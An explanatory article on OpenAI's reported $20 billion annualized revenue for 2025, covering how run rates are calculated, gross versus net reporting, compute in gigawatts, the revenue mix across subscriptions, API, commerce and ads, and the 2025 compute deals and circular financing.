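# OpenAI's report of more than $20 billion in annualized revenue for 2025

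## What Friar reported in January 2026 and what the figures mean

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. On January 18, 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post on the company's website, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. She added that revenue had grown about as fast as the company's computing capacity. OpenAI is not publicly traded and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders learn about its finances from statements like Friar's, leaks and reporters' unnamed sources. Forlini (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, an article for Fortune, that such figures often follow no accounting standard.

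Friar had held the job since June 2024. She had previously been chief executive of the neighborhood social network Nextdoor and, before that, finance chief of the payments company Square. When OpenAI (2024) announced her appointment, it said her team would continue to fund research and make sure the company could grow with its customer base. Both tasks depend on compute, the industry's word for the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Much of the January post was about compute. Friar listed three years of revenue alongside three years of computing capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power.

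| Year | Annualized revenue | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | about 1.9 GW |

Over the two years, revenue grew tenfold and compute grew 9.5-fold. Friar concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and that OpenAI would have won customers and sales faster with more compute.

In the rest of the post, Friar described how the business works. Compute supports research, research leads to better models and products, and products bring in revenue that buys more compute. She wrote that OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light by working with partners instead of owning the infrastructure, and that it commits money in stages as demand appears. She expected the company to add licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing to its subscriptions, usage fees and advertising. Under outcome-based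 pricing, a customer pays only when the AI achieves an agreed result. All three additions would give OpenAI a share of the value that customers create. She set "practical adoption" as the priority for 2026, meaning that people, companies and countries should make daily use of more of what the models can already do, especially in health, science and business.

### Annualized revenue and recognized revenue

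Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to twelve months. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules, and it is the number auditors check. Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition*, a guide to the American rules, explains the core principle that a company recognizes revenue when, or as, control of a good or service passes to the customer. A customer who pays $240 on December 1 for a year's subscription therefore adds $20 to that year's recognized revenue and $220 to the next year's.

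The two measures can differ substantially. A company that sold $10 million in January and increased its monthly sales by $2 million each month would sell $32 million in December and $252 million over the year. Its run rate, December's sales times twelve, would be $384 million, about 52% higher. Both figures would be accurate, but the yearly total includes the weaker early months and the run rate doesn't. A growing company therefore always has a year-end run rate above its revenue for the year. The two would be equal if sales were flat, and the run rate would be lower if sales were falling.

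The company can also choose which period to scale up to a full year. Suppose a promotion brings in $1.5 million on one December day, and revenue over the last four weeks of the month matches December's average.

| Period | Sales in the period | Multiplied by | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best day of December | $1.5 million | 365 | $548 million |
| Last four weeks | $28.9 million | 13 | $376 million |
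| December | $32 million | 12 | $384 million |
| October to December | $90 million | 4 | $360 million |
| The whole year | $252 million | 1 | $252 million |

A longer period smooths out accidents but lags behind growth. A very short one can turn a single good day into an apparent year.

OpenAI's advertising business later provided a real example. Friar said in early December 2026 that its annualized revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) pointed out that nobody could yet tell whether the increase would last or was only a shopping peak. One large customer can also temporarily inflate a run rate. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous report that a single company had spent half a billion dollars in one month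 on models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, because it had set no usage limits for its staff. Multiplied by twelve, that month's spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate.

Friar did not explain how OpenAI calculates its figure. The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge of the company's finances, reported that OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13 to get a figure for 52 weeks. Four weeks is a middling length for this purpose, and much less open to distortion than a single day. This account is secondhand, and OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked about the method in December 2026.

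The word "total" in that formula matters because readers expand Friar's abbreviation, ARR, as either "annualized revenue" or "annual recurring revenue", and the second implies that the money will recur. That term comes from companies that sell software by subscription. Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'*, traced how investors there settled on shared conventions: customers paid per user by the year, few customers left, and everyone kept ARR separate from both recognized revenue and signed contracts that were not yet active. Under those conditions, this year's ARR was a fair guide to next year's sales. AI companies earn much of their money from customers who try products on short pilots and whose bills swing with their usage from month to month. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were counting pilots, one-time deals and inactive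 contracts as recurring revenue. Their complaints concerned young startups, and Garfinkle reported nothing of the kind about OpenAI. But if OpenAI scales up everything it earned in four weeks, including usage fees, then its ARR is simply a run rate, and no contract guarantees that the money will recur.

Friar also did not write which weeks of 2025 the $20 billion was calculated from. The end of the year fits best with estimates in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. It puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and Anthropic's at $9 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI.

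OpenAI's annualized revenue was also reported at $13 billion in August 2025, which gives a rough ceiling for the year's sales. Eight months at the August pace, or $1.08 billion a month, and four at the full $20 billion pace, or $1.67 billion a month, come to about $15 billion. Actual sales were lower in the early months, when the annualized figure was still climbing from about $6 billion. A steady climb from $6 billion to $20 billion over the year would have brought in $13 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was therefore well short of $20 billion, which readers could have worked out in January 2026, five months before the audited accounts leaked.

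In mid-2025 the technology critic Ed Zitron, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At (2025), divided a leaked ARR of $12 billion by twelve and concluded that OpenAI had earned around $1 billion in July. He objected that readers of the business press were being led to think the company had made much more that year than it had.

### Gross and net revenue

Run rates and recognized revenue also both depend on how a company counts sales made through someone else. Businesses can buy AI models from the developer or through a cloud provider, a company such as Microsoft that rents out computing over the internet. Suppose a customer pays the cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $20. The developer books $100 of revenue and $20 of expense under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue under net reporting. It earns the same $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross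 reporting.

Under American accounting rules, whether a company reports revenue gross or net depends on whether it controls the product before it reaches the customer. A seller with control is the "principal" and reports gross, while one that only arranges for another party to supply the product is an "agent" and reports net. Under the standard from FASB, the board that writes these rules, a company can have control even if it uses other firms' goods and services, so long as it directs how those inputs combine into the final product. Control is therefore open to argument when one company's model runs on another company's servers and is sold under that other company's contract. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts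 and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net. Friar did not mention this in January. The difference greatly affects comparisons between the two companies, but matters little when comparing OpenAI's own figures from 2023 to 2025, provided its method stayed the same. In the autumn of 2026, the difference led to a $20 billion correction to OpenAI's reported run rate, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

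### A gigawatt of compute

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. AI companies describe their data centers in gigawatts because electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run, and because they can use the same unit to add up chips of different makes and ages. The figure measures how much power the equipment draws, not how many calculations it performs, and newer chips perform more calculations per watt. OpenAI's 1.9 GW in 2025 could therefore probably do a good deal more than 9.5 times the work of its 0.2 GW in 2023.

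Friar did not define the "available compute" she reported in gigawatts. A gigawatt figure can cover the chips alone or include cooling and other equipment. It can also refer to capacity that is under contract, finished, or in use. The word "available" suggests machines that OpenAI could actually use. Friar also did not write whether the figures are yearly averages or year-end levels. If the revenue column shows a December pace and the compute column a yearly average, the two cover different periods, which would weaken a claim that one follows the other.

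### What the post left out

Friar did not report recognized revenue for any of the three years, so readers could not compare OpenAI with companies that publish accounts. She also left out costs and losses, which matter more than usual for an AI company because every ChatGPT answer uses computing time, including answers to the many people who use it for free. Losses can therefore grow even when revenue triples.

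Friar listed consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions, advertising and commerce, and the API as sources of income, but gave no amounts. The API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products and pay by usage. The mix affects how steady the $20 billion is, because someone with a monthly plan tends to keep paying until they cancel, while a company on the API can cut its bill in a week by moving its traffic to a competitor. Friar also wrote that daily and weekly user numbers were at "all-time highs", again without figures.

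Friar also did not report what share of the 1.9 GW serves customers. OpenAI uses some of its compute for inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and some for research and training new models, which earn nothing until they are on sale. Friar wrote only that the company trains on its best hardware and handles high-volume work on cheaper machines. Without knowing how the capacity is divided, it is hard to test her claim that compute drives revenue.

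OpenAI was not a listed company in January 2026, so it did not have to explain its figure as fully as one would. KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) summarizes what the SEC generally expects of public companies that report a metric of their own: a clear definition, how the metric is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it.

None of this is a reason to think the $20 billion figure is false. Writing about Anthropic's run rates, Willison argued that a company would commit securities fraud if it made up such numbers and announced them while raising money. He also argued that the true numbers come out once the company files to go public. Friar's figure did not appear in a funding announcement, so the argument applies to it less directly, but OpenAI was seeking investors at the time and discussing a stock market listing. The argument also concerns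 only whether the figure is true, and an accurate run rate still leaves out everything described in the paragraphs above.

### The week of the post

On January 16, two days before Friar's post, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described a test that would begin within weeks among logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans would stay ad-free. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the move to an effort to find new sources of revenue before a possible listing. In her post, Friar briefly defended the plan, arguing that relevant offers are valuable to people who are about to buy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reported that she defended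 it again on January 21 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as a way to bring AI to people who cannot pay.

The company was also raising large sums of money. Investors had valued it at about $500 billion in its latest completed share sale, according to Fortune (2026). Muppidi and Roof's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Tens of Billions at Valuation Around $750 Billion* had already reported preliminary talks, citing three people with knowledge of them. Three days after the post, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) reported, also from unnamed sources, that chief executive Sam Altman had been meeting state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi and was seeking $50 billion or more at a valuation of $750 billion to $830 billion. The Japanese investor SoftBank had completed a $40 billion investment less than a month earlier, Quartz noted. Friar told a Fox interviewer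 that week that a stock market listing was a question of when, not whether. Her post on record growth and careful spending suited a company seeking investors, whatever her reasons for writing it.

Most news reports repeated the table, but they differed on what its revenue column measured. Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, kept Friar's meaning. Fortune instead expanded ARR as "annual recurring revenue". Knobloch's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*, on the German technology site heise, said OpenAI had more than tripled its annual revenue and passed $20 billion, which treats an annualized rate as revenue for the full year. *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'*, on the British trade site ITPro, correctly spelled out ARR as an annualized run rate, but its subheading said OpenAI made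 $20 billion in 2025.

Other outlets gave the revenue less emphasis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) led with data center capacity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* (2026) suggested that the bigger news might be OpenAI's turn toward business customers, and described Anthropic as the favorite in that market.

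## 2023 to 2025: how revenue grew and who paid it

OpenAI had paying customers before it released ChatGPT. It opened its first commercial product, the API, to developers in June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020), three months before it licensed its GPT-3 language model to Microsoft. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives annualized revenue of only $36 million for 2021 and $200 million for 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022. A month later, Altman said that OpenAI would have to make money from it at some point because the computing costs were "eye-watering" (Fortune, 2023).

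Over the next three years, OpenAI added subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, credits for heavy users and a fee on purchases, and finally made plans for advertising. The main difference among these sources of income is whether revenue rises with use. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer uses it, while an API bill rises with every request.

### Subscriptions

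OpenAI began charging individuals for ChatGPT in February 2023. *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered access at busy times, faster answers and early use of new features for $20 a month. The first subscribers therefore paid largely for priority access to scarce computing capacity. Everyone else kept the free version, which OpenAI said the subscriptions would help support.

OpenAI later added two consumer plans: Pro, which cost far more than Plus, and ChatGPT Go, which cost less. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) reported that Pro gave unlimited access to OpenAI's most powerful models. Go started in India in August 2025, where OpenAI listed it at ₹399 a month, or less than $5, and then spread to 170 more countries. *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its United States launch on January 16, two days before Friar's post.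 Go subscribers get ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as free users. Plus adds stronger reasoning models and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Pro adds the most powerful model.

Employers buy seats, each of which is a paid account for one worker. ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organizations, came out in August 2023, and OpenAI negotiates its price with each customer. The smaller Team plan, later renamed Business, followed in January 2024. Team buyers got a shared workspace, account management tools and a promise that OpenAI would not train its models on their data.

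| Plan | Buyer | Launch | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | individuals | February 2023 | $20 |
| Enterprise | large organizations | August 2023 | negotiated |
| Team (later Business) | smaller workplaces | January 2024 | $25 per seat billed yearly, $30 billed monthly |
| Pro | individuals | December 2024 | $200 |
| Go | individuals | August 2025 (India), January 2026 (US) | $8 in the US |

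For Enterprise, VentureBeat reported that some users had received quotes of $60 per person.

A Plus subscriber who asks ten questions a month and one who asks a thousand both pay $20, although the second costs OpenAI much more to serve. Workplace plans also charge per seat rather than by use, so a company with 200 Team seats on yearly billing pays $60,000 a year whether its staff use ChatGPT hourly or not at all. Heavier use helps OpenAI only indirectly, if it makes customers less likely to cancel or more likely to add seats or move to a more expensive plan.

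Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* criticized the consumer business because fixed subscriptions lack "expansion", the growth in spending that a seller gets from existing customers. OpenAI's range of plans partly addresses this, since someone who runs into Go's limits can move up to Plus for another $12 a month. But moving from Plus to Pro costs another $180 a month, so OpenAI earns nothing extra from a wide range of fairly heavy users who stay on Plus.

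### Paying by use

API customers pay by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Harvey, a startup that sells an AI assistant to lawyers, builds its product on OpenAI's models through the API, and the search company Perplexity uses them the same way for part of its service. When more lawyers use Harvey, it sends OpenAI more tokens and owes more money.

Fortune (2023) reported in March 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, cost 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, or $2 per million, a tenth of what OpenAI had charged for its other GPT-3.5 models. GPT-4, released the same month, cost $30 per million tokens the customer sent and $60 per million the model wrote, according to Sacra. A customer whose program sent GPT-4 10 million tokens a month and got back 1 million would have paid $360 a month, or $720 if the program's traffic doubled.

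API revenue stays proportional to use only while prices stay the same. By October 2026 the same monthly workload cost $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol, a much better model than GPT-4, so a customer would need twelve times the 2023 volume to spend as much as in 2023. Sacra points out that volume can grow by that much, because coding agents and background tasks consume many more tokens per person than conversations do. API revenue therefore grows only when use rises fast enough to outweigh falling prices, as it easily did from 2023 to 2025.

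Spending on the API grows in proportion to the tokens used, so a developer whose program fails at its task pays for both the failed attempt and any retry. Friar's description of the API in January as a business where "spend grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered" is therefore not strictly accurate.

Credits bring some of this to the workplace plans. Each seat includes a usage allowance, and the employer can buy credits to go beyond it, mostly for work that staff hand to agents such as Codex. The company with 200 seats would still pay its $60,000, plus an amount that depends on how much its programmers delegate. Friar presented this as a way to make costs follow "real work getting done", but gave no figure for credit sales. Credit sales probably mattered more by the end of 2025 than at its start. OpenAI reported in November that use of Codex had grown tenfold since August (*1 million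 business customers*, 2025).

### Commerce and advertising

On September 29, 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy goods inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the feature, Instant Checkout, which started with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and one item per order. It also promised to add more than a million merchants who use the shop software Shopify. Buyers pay nothing extra, and merchants pay OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI did not disclose the size of the fee, and that it refunds the fee if the buyer returns the product.

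Commerce revenue rises with completed purchases, so OpenAI earns nothing from someone who spends an hour comparing espresso machines and then buys one in a shop. This revenue was almost certainly tiny in 2025 compared with subscriptions. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, OpenAI would need $10 billion of purchases a year to earn $200 million, or 1% of the $20 billion annualized total.

OpenAI also promised that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT recommends. But it said that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT ranks them by price, availability, quality and whether they offer Instant Checkout.

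OpenAI had been reluctant to run ads before its plan of January 16, 2026. Altman had called them a "last resort" about two years earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. OpenAI planned to put the first ads, labeled, at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product matched the conversation. Users could dismiss an ad, ask why they had seen it and turn off personalization. OpenAI would show no ads to people who said they were under 18 or whom its systems classified as under 18, and none near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Yet two days later Friar named health as one of three areas where she most wanted people to use the models more.

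OpenAI wrote that advertisers would have no influence on answers and no access to conversations, and that it would not design ChatGPT to maximize the time people spend in it. The last promise limits the business because ad revenue grows with the number of conversations in which someone might buy something, so ads give OpenAI a reason to want more use from people who pay nothing. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 to join the trial, according to Sacra, and OpenAI later dropped the minimum.

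Go subscribers in the US would see ads as well, so OpenAI would earn a flat subscription fee and a varying amount of ad revenue from them. The ad test began in February 2026, too late to contribute to the $20 billion.

### Who paid

For most of these three years, OpenAI's revenue came mainly from individuals on the $20 plan. Fortune reported that revenue had reached $80 million a month by August 2023, a pace of just under $1 billion a year. That pace had doubled by the end of 2023, according to Friar's figures.

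The API also grew quickly, reaching $1 billion of annualized revenue by March 2024, three times its mid-2023 level, according to The Information. OpenAI's total was then $3.4 billion, so the API brought in roughly 29% if both figures are for the same month. The API had also overtaken Microsoft's own service for selling access to OpenAI's models.

Friar gave the first official breakdown that October. Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying consumers* reported her telling Bloomberg television that about 75% of the business came from consumer subscriptions. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users, and between 5% and 6% of free users were becoming paying ones. If that was also the share of users who paid at any one time, OpenAI had 12.5 million to 15 million subscribers. At $20 a month, they would bring in $3 billion to $3.6 billion a year. If that was 75% of revenue,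 the total would be $4 billion to $4.8 billion. Her figures are therefore consistent with the $3.4 billion of the spring and the $5.5 billion that OpenAI later gave for December 2024, since the total falls between them.

These figures are harder to reconcile with The Information's. An API share of 29% and a consumer share of 75% add up to 104%, before counting revenue from the million workplace seats OpenAI had sold by September 2024. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT subscriptions grew faster than the API between spring and autumn.

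In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its run rate had reached $10 billion. The figure included consumer subscriptions, workplace ChatGPT and the API. It excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, a spokesperson told CNBC. Willison's *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* quotes the CNBC report. Excluding one-time deals makes a run rate more trustworthy, since one large payment can inflate it. The case for excluding Microsoft is weaker, since a licensing partner pays year after year. Without Microsoft's payments, the $10 billion somewhat understated OpenAI's total revenue.

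The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue* cited a spokesperson who said the company had multiplied its current monthly revenue by 12. The Information later reported that OpenAI multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13. If sales are steady, the two methods agree to within about 2%, so the difference hardly matters. The gap is larger for the end of 2024, when annualized revenue was $5.5 billion according to OpenAI in June 2025 and $6 billion according to Friar in January 2026. Friar may have rounded up or counted something that the June figure left out. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) added that the company had told investors to expect revenue of $12.7 billion for 2025.

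By the autumn, consumers' share of revenue had slipped a little, to 70% of about $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Global Trade Magazine's *OpenAI Hits $13B Revenue, Fueled by Consumer Subscriptions* (2025). The Financial Times also reported that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users were paying. At $20 a month, those 40 million people would bring in $9.6 billion a year, close to the $9.1 billion that 70% implies. The share of users who paid had barely changed in a year, and consumer revenue had grown because ChatGPT had three times as many users.

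Workplace seats grew faster. OpenAI counted 2 million paying business users in February 2025, 3 million in June and more than 7 million in November, with a 40% rise in the last two months of that period. In November it also announced a million business customers. This figure counts organizations that pay for workplace ChatGPT or the API, not seats, so a bank with 50,000 seats and a two-person startup using the API each count as one.

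Friar put the consumer share at the start of 2026 even lower, at 60%. She told CNBC at Davos in January that enterprise customers made up 40% of the business and could reach 50% by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*. In August she told shareholders that "we entered the year at 60-40", according to a person at the meeting who spoke to the technology site TNW for *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. By then, OpenAI's revenue from businesses had passed its revenue from consumers.

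| Period | Annualized revenue | Consumer share | Consumer revenue | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $5.5 billion | 75% | $4.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $13 billion | 70% | $9.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 60% | $12 billion | $8 billion |

By these figures, consumers supplied two thirds of the growth between late 2024 and autumn 2025, and businesses supplied nearly 60% of the growth in the last months of 2025. The shift toward businesses may be less sharp than it looks, because the shares were reported on different occasions, one of them through a newspaper, and nobody has published how OpenAI decides which customers count as businesses. A freelancer who uses Plus for work is presumably counted as a consumer.

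### An approximate split of the $20 billion

Outside analysts often divide OpenAI's revenue between ChatGPT and the API rather than between consumers and enterprise. Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy* attributes 73% of 2025 revenue to ChatGPT and 27% to the API, but doesn't explain its method. Sacra's 73% for ChatGPT and Friar's 60% for consumers can both be right, because Sacra counts workplace ChatGPT under ChatGPT, while Friar counts it in the 40% for enterprise.

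Together, the two give a rough estimate for all three main businesses. The estimate assumes that Friar's enterprise share includes the API, as it must if consumer and enterprise make up the whole company, and that almost no API revenue comes from consumers.

| | ChatGPT | API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $12 billion | about $0 | $12 billion |
| Enterprise | $2.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $8 billion |
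| Total | $14.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $20 billion |

Seat numbers provide a separate check on the $2.6 billion estimate for workplace ChatGPT. OpenAI had more than 7 million seats in November 2025 and more than 9 million in February 2026, so it probably had 8 million to 9 million at the end of the year. At the Team plan's price of $25 to $30 a month, those seats would bring in $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion a year. The agreement is partly luck, because large customers may get discounts or pay more for Enterprise, but it suggests that the estimate is about right.

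A similar calculation supports the consumer figure. OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, by Sacra's count, and 50 million people paying $20 a month, the price of Plus, would bring in $12 billion a year. Errors may again cancel out, because Go subscribers pay less than half the price of Plus, while each Pro subscriber pays as much as ten Plus subscribers.

The estimate for workplace ChatGPT is the least certain of the three because it comes from subtracting one uncertain number from another. If the enterprise share was between 38% and 42% and the API share between 22% and 32%, enterprise revenue would be $7.6 billion to $8.4 billion and API revenue $4.4 billion to $6.4 billion, leaving $1.2 billion to $4 billion for workplace seats. Consumer revenue would be $11.6 billion to $12.4 billion. The two sources also cover different periods. Sacra's split is for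 all of 2025, while Friar's is for the end of the year, when the API's share may well have been above 27%.

Sacra's profile treats the $20 billion as excluding Microsoft licensing, as the June figure did, though Friar did not say so. Another Sacra analysis estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 came from API use that Microsoft resold through its Azure cloud, after Microsoft took its share. The two statements are consistent only if these resales do not count as licensing. If the $20 billion includes them, about $2 billion of the $5.4 billion in API revenue came through Microsoft.

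### The API's $1 billion month

On January 22, four days after Friar's post, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in the past month "just from our API business". He added that people thought of the company mostly as ChatGPT, but that the API team was doing amazing work.

Business Insider reported this as monthly sales. Briefly, an aggregator, reproduces the headline, *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month from something*, along with Altman's words. Altman had described a change in annualized revenue. If the API's annualized revenue rises by $1 billion, its monthly sales rise by a twelfth of that, about $83 million. The headline overstated the increase twelvefold and presented it as the total.

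The misreading is also inconsistent with Friar's figures. An API that earned $1 billion a month would bring in $12 billion a year, or 60% of OpenAI's revenue, but all business customers together accounted for 40%. The Decoder pointed out that the $1 billion was about 5% of the company's total run rate, and that it represented growth, not the API's share of revenue.

Even when read correctly, the extra $1 billion is a large increase. It is a rise of about 19% in one month for an API business of $5.4 billion, or 16% to 23% across the wider range of $4.4 billion to $6.4 billion. Altman did not say which weeks he compared, and comparing mid-January with the Christmas holidays would make growth look faster than it was.

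## 2025: the computing contracts and the fear of a bubble

On November 6, 2025, Altman put OpenAI's promised spending on computing capacity at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the company's annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The total included signed contracts, letters of intent, and plans. Investors and politicians began to ask how firm the promises were, who would pay for them, and whether the industry had become a bubble.

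### The commitments

The largest figure came first, in a plan announced on January 21. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting immediately with $100 billion. The first shareholders were OpenAI, SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

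| Partner | Announced in 2025 | Size | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | January 21 | $500 billion, 10 GW | four years | plan |
| CoreWeave | March, May, September | up to $22.4 billion | not stated | contracts |
| Oracle | July | more than $300 billion, up to 4.5 GW | five years | agreement, terms unpublished |
| Nvidia | September 22 | at least 10 GW | from the second half of 2026 | letter of intent |
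| AMD | October 6 | 6 GW | from the second half of 2026 | contract, binding for the first 1 GW |
| Broadcom | October 13 | 10 GW | second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | term sheet |
| Microsoft | October 28 | $250 billion | not stated | contract |
| Amazon | November 3 | $38 billion | seven years | contract |

Four of these partners rent out computing. CoreWeave (2025), a cloud company that specializes in AI, listed three contracts with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. In October OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft, and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The following week OpenAI (2025) announced the $38 billion agreement with Amazon. The companies aimed to have all the capacity running before the end of 2026.

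The Oracle agreement is harder to classify. In September, OpenAI (2025) described it as a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years, but Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle's $300B Stargate Deal* cautioned that neither company had published binding terms. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* reported that Oracle's backlog, meaning signed contracts not yet booked as revenue, stood at $455 billion at the end of August, up 359% in a year. That rise of about $356 billion indirectly supports OpenAI's description, because it would be difficult to explain without a contract of roughly that size.

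The other three partners supply chips. The agreement with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was a letter of intent, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that the companies still had to settle the details. OpenAI had signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the final contract, with Broadcom, which was to help build chips that OpenAI had designed (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI (2025) called its 6 GW deal with Nvidia's competitor AMD a "definitive agreement", but according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the SEC, OpenAI's binding commitment covers only the first gigawatt.

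Altman did not itemize the $1.4 trillion. The four cloud deals add up to about $610 billion, less than half of it. The three chip deals come to 26 GW, nearly fourteen times the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had in 2025. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the cost of building a gigawatt at around $50 billion. At that rate, the 26 GW would cost $1.3 trillion, and adding the cloud deals would bring the total to $1.9 trillion, well above Altman's figure. The deals probably overlap, since an Nvidia chip can sit in a data center that Oracle builds and rents to OpenAI. Stargate overlaps with them too, since OpenAI counts the Oracle sites and its CoreWeave projects toward it.

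Much of the $1.4 trillion therefore probably came from chip deals that OpenAI could still change or abandon. Altman described the total loosely, writing "We are looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion" in a post quoted by ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Critics and reporters often repeated the number as if OpenAI already owed it.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money or shares to a customer, who uses them to buy the supplier's products. The AMD deal is the best documented example. On October 5, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each and expires in October 2030. The arrangement works as follows:

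1. OpenAI commits to buying 1 GW of AMD's chips, either directly or through a data center partner.
2. Once AMD has delivered them, OpenAI earns the right to a first batch of shares. It earns more as purchases rise toward 6 GW, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the last of them $600.
3. OpenAI pays a cent per share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million, and can sell the shares at the market price.
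4. OpenAI can spend the proceeds on more AMD chips.
5. AMD's sales rise, which may lift its share price and make the rest of the warrant more valuable.

According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion before the announcement, or about $165 a share. The 160 million shares were therefore worth about $26 billion. AMD's stock jumped on the news, and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts* soon valued them at more than $35 billion. At $600 each, they would be worth $96 billion. AMD's finance chief expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the deal, so at that price the shares could pay for most or even all of the chips. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the new shares would reduce their stake to about 91%.

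Nvidia's plan was simpler. It intended to invest up to $100 billion in cash in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put each of the 10 GW into service. If Nvidia spread the full amount evenly, OpenAI would receive $10 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of the estimated $50 billion cost of building one. OpenAI and its partners would have to find the rest elsewhere.

Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the price of a tractor, and the farmer repays the loan from the harvest. This is ordinary vendor finance, because people who buy food ultimately pay for the tractor. The arrangement becomes a problem when the customer has too little outside income to pay and would not have bought without the supplier's money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup with $1 billion in revenue, and the startup spends the $10 billion on chips. The chipmaker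 reports $10 billion in sales, although people outside the arrangement have spent only $1 billion. An investor who treats those sales as a measure of public demand for AI will overestimate it tenfold.

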